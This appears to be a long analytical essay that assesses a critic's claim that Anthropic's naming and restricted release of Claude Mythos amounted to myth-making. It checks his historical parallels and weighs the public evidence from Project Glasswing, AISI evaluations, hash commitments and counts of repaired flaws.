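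Malik's theory also doesn't explain the name Fable well. Most people will only ever use the public version, so a company that wanted the public in "mythos-mode" should have given that version its most imposing name. Anthropic instead chose a word that ordinarily means a made-up story. Capybara, if it was ever a serious candidate and not just a working title, also fits the theory poorly, because a rodent's name is unlikely to inspire reverence.

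The best evidence for Malik came after he had published. From 9 June, the product names marked the division between trusted and untrusted people that he had complained of, with Mythos for approved users and Fable for everybody else. Anthropic confirmed in its footnote that the names differed because of the safeguards. This supports his description of what the company was doing, but it is weaker evidence of the motive, since customers need to know which version they are getting, and two separate names are clearer than one name with a qualifier.

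The first two explanations together cover most of the facts. Anthropic had a new tier and wanted a name that sounded bigger than Opus, and somebody liked a Greek word that could be given a flattering meaning. That would explain the price, the change in Anthropic's explanation and the choice of Fable. Malik's theory adds an intention that none of these facts requires. The facts don't rule it out, though, because a company with a hidden motive could have published the same pages.

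### Whether Amodei named the model

Malik calls Amodei "the man who named the model" without giving a source. A few paragraphs later he writes, more safely, that "Anthropic named the model". Anthropic credits no individual on the April launch page, and in the June footnote it says only that "we've given them different names". Amodei runs the company and very probably approved the name. He may also have thought of it, but nothing Anthropic published at either launch shows that he did.

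The point matters because Malik makes it right after quoting Amodei's "rite of passage" sentence, and he wants the reader to conclude that the person who wrote that prophecy also chose the product name. The dates allow for that, since staff were using the model by late February and the name was in the drafts by late March. But if a marketing team proposed Mythos and Amodei simply approved it, the quotation is evidence of how Amodei writes but not of why the model has its name. Malik would then have only the company's conduct to support his argument about intent.

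### Whether the name affected anyone's judgement

Malik thought the name made Anthropic look too solemn, but others had objected to it more than two months earlier for a different reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, was reminded of the Cthulhu Mythos, the body of horror fiction that grew out of H. P. Lovecraft's stories about monstrous ancient gods. Yudkowsky said such a name would be fun at any other software company, but was unserious at one "flirting with extinction".

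Mowshowitz, who quotes these remarks, had first thought of epics and Greek gods. He worried more about how the name might affect the model. A language model learns associations between words from its training text and may apply them to its own name, so he wanted Anthropic to choose the name that would make the model behave best. He urged the company to drop Mythos while it still could, but it kept the name. The footnote about Greek civilisation may have been a reply to the talk of Cthulhu, though Anthropic hasn't said so.

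Some people ran a rough test by asking an existing Claude model what it associated with the name, using a private mode that was supposed to ignore their earlier settings. Yudkowsky took the answers as support for his objection. He then discovered that Claude carried users' stated preferences into that mode, and that it tended to associate the name with Lovecraft when those preferences primed it to be more technical. Others found the connection tenuous, and Mowshowitz eventually called it "hit and miss". The setting can easily produce the association that the questioner is looking for.

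These commentators variously took the name as a larger size, a horror story, a way of organising facts, a touch of Greek grandeur, and an order to believe. A name that people interpret so differently does not work well as an instruction. Malik could reply that the name only needs to sound grand, because impressed people ask fewer questions whether or not they can say what impressed them. Mowshowitz's first reaction fits that, but he was soon demanding that Anthropic change the name, so being impressed had not made him uncritical.

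Coverage of the June launch gives a little more evidence. Anthropic's announcement included many stories, such as Stripe, the payments company, reporting that Fable 5 had compressed "months of engineering into days". Spokes Wiki's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic announcement)*, part of an online collection of notes on AI, calls the benchmark claims "narrative, not numeric". That criticism is only half fair, because Anthropic also published charts, from which The Decoder took its figures. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 percent. The Decoder attributed most of the claims to Anthropic and noted where the company had given no specific benchmarks, as with the model's ability to improve its results by taking notes.

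Neither of these writers accepted the story passively. But two examples can't show that the name had no effect, since the same writers might have been even stricter about a model called Opus 5. None of the commentators discussed here compared how human readers responded to Mythos and to another name.

In a similar but older experiment with metaphors, reported in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people work with what they believed was an AI agent. Human operators produced the replies without knowing how the researchers had described the agent to each participant. Some participants had read a metaphor that suggested low competence, such as a toddler, and others had read one that suggested high competence. The agent performed at a human level in both cases, but people rated it better when the metaphor had led them to expect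 less. In a separate study, the researchers found that metaphors of high competence and warmth made people more eager to try a system.

If this applied to Mythos, a grand name would attract customers and then make them harder to satisfy, which is close to the reverse of Malik's fear. But it may well not apply, because the experiment came before ChatGPT, a toddler is a much clearer metaphor than an unfamiliar Greek noun, and the participants had used the agent before they judged it, which almost nobody outside Project Glasswing could do with Mythos Preview. Khadpe and colleagues asked about usability and willingness to cooperate, but they didn't measure how much proof people demand, which is what Malik's claim is about.

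## The historical parallels: Augustus, divine right, Manifest Destiny and Silicon Valley

Malik uses four historical cases to support his claim that a story can stop people from asking questions. He has many of the facts right, but people argued about all four stories at the time, and some of their arguments survive.

### Augustus

Malik says that Augustus, the first Roman emperor, was too careful to declare himself a god. He let the eastern provinces worship him, but distanced himself from the practice in Rome and cultivated a reputation for reluctance.

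This is broadly correct. The historian Cassius Dio, writing in the third century, reports that in 29 BC Augustus allowed the Greeks of two provinces in what is now Turkey to dedicate sacred precincts to him. He told the Roman citizens living there to worship the goddess Roma and the deified Julius Caesar instead. In Rome he refused temples to himself and melted down silver statues of himself to pay for offerings to Apollo. But he called himself the son of a god, because the Senate had deified Caesar, his adoptive father. He was worshipped in the west too, with an altar to Roma and Augustus at Lyon and another at Tarraco in Spain.

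Malik makes emperor worship sound like a scheme Augustus ran from above. In *Rituals and Power* (1984), the historian Simon Price argued that the Greek cities often took the initiative. They had honoured kings with similar rituals for centuries, and the rituals helped them make sense of a ruler whose power came from outside their world. Price's account weakens the charge of manipulation, but it fits Malik's idea that people inhabit a mythos and don't verify it.

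Tacitus, writing about a century after Augustus died, says some Romans complained at the time of the funeral that the emperor had left no honours for the gods, because he wanted temples and priests of his own. According to Dio, Augustus's widow, Livia, gave a senator a million sesterces for swearing that he had seen Augustus rise to heaven.

### Virgil and the *Aeneid*

In Malik's account, Augustus commissioned the *Aeneid*, Virgil's epic about the Trojan ancestors of Rome. When Virgil was dying, he asked for the poem to be burned, but Augustus overruled him because he needed what Malik calls "the mythos" to survive.

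Kosmos Society's *The fate of the Aeneid* identifies the main source as a second-century biography by Suetonius, which survives in a fourth-century version. In *The Life of Vergil*, Suetonius writes that the poet set out for Greece and Asia, intending to spend three years improving the *Aeneid*. Before leaving Italy, he had asked his friend Varius to burn it if anything happened to him, but Varius had flatly refused. Virgil caught a fever on the journey, and as he lay dying at Brundisium in 19 BC, he kept calling for his book-boxes so that he could burn the poem himself, but nobody brought them. In the end he made no specific request about it. He left his writings to Varius and another friend, Tucca, on condition that they publish nothing he would not have published himself. Varius published the *Aeneid* at Augustus's request, making a few small corrections and leaving the unfinished lines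 as they were.

Malik therefore has the outline right, although a friend had refused Virgil's wish to have the poem burned before the emperor intervened. But he gets the motive wrong. Malik himself says Virgil thought the poem unfinished, and Virgil would not have planned three more years of work on it if he had turned against its story. The episode may also be less certain than Malik assumes. Living Poets' *Virgil*, a guide from Durham University, calls the order to burn the poem a legend.

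It is also uncertain whether Augustus commissioned the work. Suetonius doesn't say that he did, and writes that Virgil's own "special aim" was to give an account of the origins of Rome and of Augustus. He does report that Augustus, while away on campaign, sent pleading and jokingly threatening letters asking for a first draft or any section Virgil liked. Virgil kept him waiting a long time, then read him three of the twelve books. Servius, who wrote a commentary on Virgil around AD 400, says that Augustus proposed the poem. Macrobius, writing slightly later, quotes a letter in which Virgil tells the emperor that he must have been almost out of his mind to begin so large a task. Augustus seems to have encouraged the poem and benefited from it, but the early evidence doesn't establish that he commissioned it.

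Scholars also disagree about whether the *Aeneid* simply praises Augustus. In the sixth book, the ghost of Aeneas's father shows him the future heroes of Rome, including Augustus, who will bring back a golden age. Aeneas then leaves the underworld by an ivory gate, which Virgil has just described as the gate of false dreams. At the end of the poem, Aeneas kills a beaten enemy who is begging for mercy, although his father had told the Romans to spare the defeated. Adam Parry argued in 1963 that the poem has two voices, one of public triumph and one of private regret. Others think Roman readers would have accepted the killing as just revenge. If Parry is right, the most famous piece of Augustan myth-making also casts doubt on what it celebrates.

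Some Roman readers criticized the *Aeneid*. Suetonius mentions a hostile book called *The Scourge of Aeneas* and eight volumes that listed the lines Virgil had borrowed. The scholar Asconius wrote a reply to Virgil's detractors, mostly answering charges about history and the borrowings from Homer. Evidently some readers were checking Rome's founding story against what they knew of the past.

Malik says that Amodei "is making the same calculation" as Augustus, because Anthropic named the model, controls access to it and decides what story people hear. But Augustus published the Aeneid against Virgil's wishes, while Anthropic held back its own model. Anthropic also doesn't decide every story people hear about Mythos, since Malik's own essay is hostile to the company.

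### Divine right before the trial

Malik calls divine right the "operating system" of medieval monarchy and says that nobody could use evidence to question it because the claim was untestable. He dates the doctrine too early. Medieval kings did say that they ruled by the grace of God, but Bracton, a thirteenth-century treatise on English law, placed the king under God and under the law. The full doctrine, that a king answers to God alone and his subjects may never resist him, belongs mainly to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Its defenders developed it in disputes with popes who claimed the power to depose kings and with Protestant and Catholic writers who justified rebellion.

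One of those defenders was James VI of Scotland, later James I of England, who published *The True Law of Free Monarchies* in 1598. He argued from the Bible, Scottish history and a comparison between a king and a father. He also replied to objections, including the claim that a coronation oath is a contract which a king can break. He came closer to what Malik describes in a 1610 speech to the English Parliament, when he said "I will not be content that my power be disputed upon". But in the same sentence he promised to give reasons for what he did with it.

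Sir Robert Filmer gave the doctrine its best-known English defence in *Patriarcha*, which appeared in 1680, long after his death. He argued that God had given Adam authority over his children and that the authority of kings descends from it. John Locke answered him at length in the first of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Locke's case runs in stages:

1. Adam had no such authority over his children or over the world.
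2. If he did have it, his heirs had no right to it.
3. If they had a right to it, no law of nature or of God settles who the right heir is in every case.
4. Even if some law did settle that, nobody now knows which family is the eldest line from Adam.

In the fourth stage, Locke demanded evidence, since a king who inherits from Adam should be able to prove his descent. He also pointed out that Filmer quoted the commandment to honour one's father and mother but left out the mother. Malik is therefore wrong that the claim was immune to this kind of examination, though he is right that James would have liked it to be and that disputing it could be dangerous.

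### The trial of Charles I

Malik considers the execution of James's son, Charles I, revolutionary because it asserted that "logos, law, evidence, process, had jurisdiction over mythos". Charles's trial fits this description less well than Malik suggests.

The historian Sean Kelsey describes how the court was created. In December 1648, after years of civil war, the army removed the members of the House of Commons who wanted a treaty with the king. The remaining members drafted a measure to put him on trial, but the House of Lords rejected it on 2 January 1649. Two days later the Commons declared that the people were sovereign and that the Commons, as their representatives, were supreme. They then passed an act for the trial without the Lords, which allowed the judges to treat a refusal to plead as an admission of guilt.

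The trial of Charles I opened in Westminster Hall on 20 January 1649. Hanover College's *The Trial of Charles I, 1649* reprints an account published in London that year. Charles kept his hat on. When the prosecutor, John Cook, began to speak, the king laid his staff on Cook's shoulder two or three times and told him to stop. After the clerk read the charge, Charles refused to answer it and asked "by what Authority, I mean, lawful" they had brought him there, since there were many unlawful authorities in the world, such as highway robbers. He said that God had committed a trust to him "by old and lawful descent". But he also said that he saw no House of Lords in the room, and asked the court to show an authority that rested on scripture or on the constitution of the kingdom.

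John Bradshaw, who presided over the trial of Charles I, told the king that the law was his superior and that the people were superior to the law because they had made it. Bradshaw said a king was an officer who held his power in trust, and the people could punish him for betraying that trust. This is the principle Malik has in mind.

Bradshaw was less willing to argue over whether his own court was lawful. In the exchange in Macmillan's *The Trial of Charles I (January 1649)*, he says that "we are satisfied with our authority", which he says rests on God's authority and the kingdom's. At the next session, Charles began a prepared speech on why he could not recognise the court, but Bradshaw soon interrupted him, according to The History of London's *The Trial and Execution of King Charles I*. The king's written reasons appeared in print, including in a 1655 edition of *The Proceedings of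 the High Court of Iustice*. Charles appeared before the court four times and challenged its right to try him each time, according to UK Parliament's *The trial of Charles I in Westminster Hall*.

Charles asked for legal proof, which is logos by Malik's definitions. Bradshaw and the other judges wanted him to take their word for it, which is mythos. Both Charles and Bradshaw also appealed to God.

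Kelsey calls the proceedings "the most remarkable show-trial in English history", but he doesn't think they were a pure sham. The judges took care over legal form, argued about the charges for days and heard witnesses even though the act didn't require it. Many of them hoped the king would survive, and Kelsey finds very little firm evidence that they planned the trial simply as a way to kill him. They still sentenced him to death as a "Tyrant, Traitor, Murderer, and a public Enemy", and the executioner beheaded him on 30 January.

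A remnant of the House of Commons, backed by the army, executed Charles I, though Malik attributes the execution to "Parliament." Malik is right that the idea that rulers are subject to law was important, and it did become normal. But the court that announced it in 1649 is a poor example of how to make claims that people can question and test.

### Manifest Destiny

The strongest evidence for Malik's view of Manifest Destiny is a newspaper article that he doesn't quote. On 27 December 1845 the *New York Morning News*, edited by John O'Sullivan, discussed Oregon, which both Britain and the United States claimed. The paper called the American legal title sound, but it openly refused to rest the claim on evidence. It dismissed all the "cobweb tissues" of discovery, exploration and settlement because the country's manifest destiny to possess the continent gave it a better title than any of them.

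The phrase had first appeared that summer in an unsigned article called "Annexation", in O'Sullivan's magazine, the *Democratic Review*. The historian Julius Pratt traced it to O'Sullivan in 1927, and most writers have followed him. In a 2001 biography of the journalist Jane Cazneau, Linda Hudson argued that Cazneau wrote "Annexation", relying partly on a computer comparison of writing styles. O'Sullivan's biographer Robert Sampson disagreed. Malik states O'Sullivan's authorship as fact, though historians dispute it.

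"Annexation" was less mystical than its famous phrase. It argued from the growth of the American population and ended by predicting 250 or 300 million Americans by 1945, a claim that people could check a century later. The actual figure was about 140 million.

Robert Winthrop of Massachusetts, an opponent, mocked the phrase in the House of Representatives on 3 January 1846, a week after the Oregon article. He supposed that nobody would recognise the right it claimed in any nation except "the universal Yankee nation".

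The war with Mexico began that spring. President James Polk told Congress that Mexico had shed American blood on American soil, and the House voted for war by 174 to 14 and the Senate by 40 to 2. These majorities look like the uncritical acceptance that Malik describes, although few politicians want to vote against soldiers who are already under fire. That acceptance didn't last. In December 1847 a new congressman, Abraham Lincoln, introduced resolutions asking Polk to identify the exact spot where the blood had been shed and say whether it was American soil. The following month the House voted 85 to 81 that Polk had begun the war "unnecessarily and unconstitutionally".

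Opposition to Manifest Destiny was extensive, though not all of it was generous. Senator John Calhoun argued against annexing the whole of Mexico because he didn't want its non-white inhabitants in the Union. The historian Frederick Merk concluded in 1963 that the grand continental programme had never had national support to match its ambitions. Malik says that the people who used the phrase "experienced it as reality". That may well be true of the believers, but a great many other Americans thought it was an excuse.

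Despite the debate, the United States used the treaty of February 1848 to take about half of the territory Mexico had claimed before losing Texas. In Oregon, by contrast, Polk had accepted a compromise with Britain in 1846 that divided the territory at the 49th parallel. Britain was a far more dangerous enemy than Mexico, which explains the different results better than Manifest Destiny does, since that story supposedly covered both places.

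### Silicon Valley's founding story

Malik's fourth parallel is the technology industry, which he had covered for decades. He lists the garage, the dropout and the claim that cheap computers would set people free, and says the industry absorbed these into a story that "made wealth creation feel like world healing". His main example is Stewart Brand, who launched the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968. The catalog reviewed books and tools for young people who were leaving the cities to live in communes, and its statement of purpose began "We are as gods".

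The standard history is Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). Turner distinguishes the 1960s protesters who wanted political change from the commune-builders, who thought politics was hopeless and hoped to change society through small tools and a new consciousness. Brand belonged with the second group. Turner shows that many of their ideas came from the research culture of the Second World War and the Cold War, especially cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves through feedback. The supposed rebellion of personal computing against big institutions therefore drew heavily on work from military-funded laboratories.

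Turner supports Malik's main point but corrects one part of it. In Turner's account, Brand and his friends did much to bring the counterculture into business themselves, whereas Malik writes as though a business culture had absorbed it from outside. Brand helped start the WELL, an early online community, in 1985, and soon afterwards helped found a consultancy that advised large corporations. People from his circle later wrote for *Wired*, the magazine that presented the internet as a social revolution.

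Steve Wozniak, who founded Apple with Steve Jobs, has also disputed part of the story. He said in 2014 that the famous garage was "a bit of a myth", because they had done very little of the designing or building there. Theranos, a blood-testing company, better supports Malik's argument. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had dropped out of Stanford at 19, and she raised more than $700 million from investors who accepted the sort of story Malik describes, without showing that her machines worked. In 2015 a newspaper reporter began publishing evidence that the tests were unreliable, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

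### What Thiel said about founders

Malik's last example is Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook. Malik writes that "Peter Thiel will tell you directly" that the founding myth of a startup is structural, but he does not quote Thiel. In this account, people must believe something that is not yet true so that it can become true, and Thiel considers this vision rather than lying.

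The first part of the paraphrase is close to Thiel's own words. *'Founder as Victim, Founder as God'* (Ibled, 2025) quotes him telling Stanford students in 2012 that the best arrangement for a startup is "a quasi-mythological structure where you have a king-like founder". In his 2014 book *Zero to One*, he warned founders against believing too firmly in their own myth. But he plainly thought a company needs some myth to work, since he added that a business can also "lose all sense of myth and mistake disenchantment for wisdom" (quoted in a chapter summary by sachinjain024).

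Malik's paraphrase of Thiel is much looser on belief. In *Extract* (2022), a passage from the book on its publisher's site, Thiel defines a startup by how many people its founder can convince of "a plan to build a different future". Convincing people of a plan is different from getting them to believe a falsehood about the present. Thiel also says that a startup has to "question received ideas", which is almost the opposite of what Malik means by mythos. Malik's version is a fair interpretation of the attitude, but he presents it as something Thiel says directly.

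Thiel's advice on secrets in *Zero to One*, which The New Atlantis quotes in a review, would have supported Malik's argument better. Thiel says it is rarely wise to tell everybody everything you know, and that the right balance between telling nobody and telling everybody is a company, which he calls "a conspiracy to change the world". This is close to what Malik calls controlled revelation, and it also divides insiders from outsiders.

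Thiel also used Augustus as an example when teaching students how founders can avoid becoming targets. Wang's *Lecture notes by Peter Thiel* records him observing that Augustus "never said he was king", because that was dangerous after Brutus had killed Caesar. Augustus called himself first among equals, though Thiel doubted that the equality was real. Thiel suggested that even the title of chief executive might be a risk. Malik presents the emperor's reluctance as a trick that technology leaders repeat, while Thiel taught it as a precaution.

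Thiel's advice has limits, though. In *Notes Essays—Peter Thiel’s CS183*, taken by his student Blake Masters, Thiel says that in our society "all prophets are false prophets". He admired Jobs for seeming visionary without going too far. Malik thinks Amodei's talk of an "inevitable" rite of passage for the species helps Anthropic, but a founder following Thiel would probably have avoided it.

Ibled is as suspicious of these stories as Malik is. She argues that Thiel and Elon Musk describe the founder as a kind of monarch to justify their own power, and calls such accounts "mobilizing fictions". But she says it is difficult to tell whether the two men believe them. Malik has the same difficulty with Amodei but doesn't acknowledge it.

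### Persuasion without force

Augustus and the Stuart kings could punish people who questioned them. Late in Augustus's reign, the Senate ordered the burning of all the books of Titus Labienus, an outspoken historian. Another critic, Cassius Severus, said they would have to burn him too, since he knew the books by heart, and he ended up in exile on Crete. In England in 1683, the government charged the politician Algernon Sidney with treason, used as evidence an unpublished manuscript in which he had argued against Filmer, and beheaded him. Locke kept his name off the *Two Treatises* throughout his life. Americans, by contrast, were free to argue about Manifest Destiny, but the army moved onto Mexican and Native American land whether or not the people living there believed in it.

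Malik credits the stories in his older cases with producing obedience that soldiers and courts also helped to produce, so it is hard to tell how much the stories achieved. A man who kept quiet about the emperor's divinity may have believed the mythos, or he may have feared being punished as Labienus was.

Anthropic has no such means of enforcing belief. Customers can cancel their subscriptions, investors can put their money elsewhere, and journalists can call the company dishonest, as Malik did while a paying customer. A large company can't exile its critics, though it can use contracts, jobs and access to its products to punish criticism from people who depend on it.

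Malik could use this difference to strengthen his argument. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars from investors can't survive as much disbelief as an emperor with legions can, so it has more reason than Augustus had to tell an impressive story. Its audience also has more freedom to demand proof. The company can't forbid that, but it can control who gets enough access to the product to check its claims.

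## Withholding the model from the public

When Malik published his essay, almost nobody with an opinion about Mythos Preview had used it. Anthropic had given access to about 50 organisations in April and announced on 2 June that it would add roughly 150 more. Malik thought this arrangement, Project Glasswing, was opaque, and that no proof of the model's importance would survive scrutiny. He was largely right about Anthropic's claims of how many serious flaws the model had found, which outsiders could hardly check in June, but not about the model's ability to break into computers, which a British government institute had tested for itself that spring.

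### The programme and the butterfly

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. All of them were to look for flaws in their own programs and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and a public report within 90 days on what it had learned. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

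Anthropic expected other developers, some of them perhaps careless, to have equally capable models before long, and it wanted the people who defend important software to have a head start. It had no plans to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had built safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

The second group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

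Malik took the programme's name as a display of openness, but Anthropic gave it two meanings in a footnote. The glasswing butterfly's transparent wings let it hide in plain sight, as software flaws do. They also help it escape harm, which Anthropic compared to "the transparency we're advocating for in our approach". Malik's reading covers only the second meaning. He could also have noted that transparency protects the butterfly by making it hard to see, which is the opposite of what people want from a transparent company.

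Three of the eleven launch partners also had a financial interest in the model. Once the credits ran out, participants could buy it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### What anyone could check in April

Anthropic described three discoveries involving flaws that developers had already fixed: a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security; a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video; and a group of flaws in Linux. Any competent programmer could confirm from the fixes that the flaws had been real, but not that the model had worked without help or that a cheaper model would have missed them.

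These examples were a tiny sample. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, wrote on launch day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws found so far. They declined to describe the rest because attackers could have used the details, and admitted that this "makes some of our claims difficult to verify". Security researchers normally keep unrepaired flaws secret, so Anthropic's silence was not evidence for or against its honesty.

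The system card was also public, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives its length as 244 pages. Readers could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning was coherent and whether it had reported unflattering results, but they couldn't rerun the tests. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who suspected the announcement was overhyped and objected that "you can't evaluate it yourself".

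Journalists made the problem worse by adding to Anthropic's mythmaking. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complained that many outlets had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. The press also made a test incident from the system card more dramatic in retelling it.

### How a hash commits its author

For some of the unrepaired flaws, Carlini and colleagues used a method that lets an author prove later that a document already existed. It relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns any document into a short string of characters called a hash. They used a version of a formula named SHA-3 that always produces 56 characters. The method has five steps:

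1. Anthropic writes a document about a flaw and keeps it secret.
2. It runs the document through the formula and publishes only the hash. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the text, so attackers learn nothing.
3. Anthropic tells the software's developers about the flaw and gives them time to repair it.
4. It then publishes the document.
5. Anyone can run the document through the same formula. If the result matches the hash from April, Anthropic had this exact document in April.

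Anthropic can't change the document in the meantime without detection, because changing even a comma produces a different hash. To cheat, it would have to prepare two documents with the same hash and choose between them later. The formula has 2^224 possible results, and finding two documents that share one would take about 2^112 attempts, a number with 34 digits. No existing computer could make anywhere near that many.

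Until Anthropic publishes a document, however, readers cannot tell from its hash what the document says. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files "could be empty". The April post also contained only fifteen hashes, although Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of flaws.

Anthropic promised to publish each document no later than 135 days after it reported the flaw to the developers. Its staff first had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February, so the earliest deadline would have fallen in July, a month after Malik's essay. The promise also has a loophole, because Anthropic decides when to report each flaw and therefore when the 135 days begin.

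On 22 May Anthropic opened a public ledger of hashes for flaws it had reported or planned to report. Without such a record, a dishonest author could publish hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the good ones. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash from the ledger, and it marks the ones it withdraws. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An independently saved copy of the ledger is therefore more trustworthy than the date printed in it.

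The ledger started slowly. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined it on 9 June and reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had not revealed ten entries although its usual 90-day limit had passed. He also thought Anthropic's disclosure policy contradicted itself about when the company would publish details. The policy allows extensions, so the ten late entries did not necessarily violate it.

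In Malik's terms, a hash belongs with logos because it lets people check Anthropic's claims later. But on 7 June, readers still had to take most of those claims on trust.

### What only insiders could check

In its May progress report, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. It didn't name the bank, so outsiders couldn't check the claim. It also said that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had included over five times as many patches as usual. The number of patches is public, but only Palo Alto Networks knows how many of them resulted from using the model. By 2 June, Anthropic was saying that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

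Anthropic's best-known claim was that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws. The launch page stated this as fact, but a technical post by Carlini and colleagues, published the same day, presented it as an extrapolation. Claude had rated the severity of the flaws itself, and hired experts had reviewed 198 of the reports, giving exactly the same rating as Claude in 89 percent of them. If that held for the remaining findings, Carlini and colleagues wrote, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. Most people would have seen only the launch page's unconditional claim.

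Anthropic published both the claim and the qualification but put the claim where far more people would read it. This supports Malik's charge of controlled revelation better than anything in his essay.

Malik's comparison with a priesthood fits less well, because people who worked with the model or its findings could publicly express disappointment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects several of their assessments. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of flaw. The curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings, only one of which was a real security flaw, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than earlier tools.

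### What the outside tests found

The strongest evidence against Malik comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks, which require an AI to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

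AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

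The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten, as often as the earlier version of Mythos Preview had. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and no cyber catastrophe had followed, as sceptics told Epoch AI's readers. That makes Anthropic's caution look somewhat excessive, although its partners used the stronger version of Mythos Preview.

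AISI's results meet Malik's standard of scrutiny reasonably well. The institute designed the tests, ran them itself and published the failures along with the successes, though it depends on developers for early access to their models, and most outsiders can't repeat its work. Malik could also object that he asked for proof of the model's importance, which a score in a simulation doesn't provide. But he set no standard for importance, so it's hard to know what evidence would have satisfied him.

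Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published its review four days after Malik's essay. Epoch treated exploiting a known flaw and finding a new one as separate skills. For exploiting flaws, it combined about fifteen tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The tests that contributed most to the result included AISI's simulations and one test that Anthropic had created, so the index was not completely independent of the company.

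Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's skill at finding flaws, because no good test of it remained. It found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262 percent more in May. The new model may not explain all of the rise, because Anthropic had also started paying for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a security startup, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for one.

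Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Schneier had gone further and said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. Epoch AI's evidence doesn't settle whether he was right. Wiblin had presented an explainer video about the danger a few days after the announcement, but later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated it.

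### Counting the repairs

Project Glasswing was supposed to make software safer, so the number of flaws repaired matters more than the number the model found. Outsiders can follow only Anthropic's own work on open-source software, because Microsoft or Cisco can repair a flaw in its own products without telling anyone which model found it.

Anthropic publishes two different counts of repairs. Its dashboard counts every reported flaw for which developers have since released a fix. The ledger lists far fewer entries as "fixed".

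| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Repaired, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The May count of repairs comes from Coopersmith's message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), in which he complained that the two counts didn't match.

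In November Garrity published a harsher review. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that he counted 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of open-source programs. Garrity concluded that the programme was overwhelming maintainers with "underwhelming findings".

The figure of 217 makes the programme look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard and pointed out that developers had repaired 629 flaws, almost three times as many. Anthropic (2026) says on its dashboard that it had reported 5,087 flaws by then, so developers had repaired about 12 percent of them seven months after the launch, up from 6 percent in May.

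People are the bottleneck, because someone has to confirm that each finding is real, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to write and release the repair. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanner whose findings they could sort through themselves. This helps maintainers who want it, but it also moves work from a rich company to unpaid programmers.

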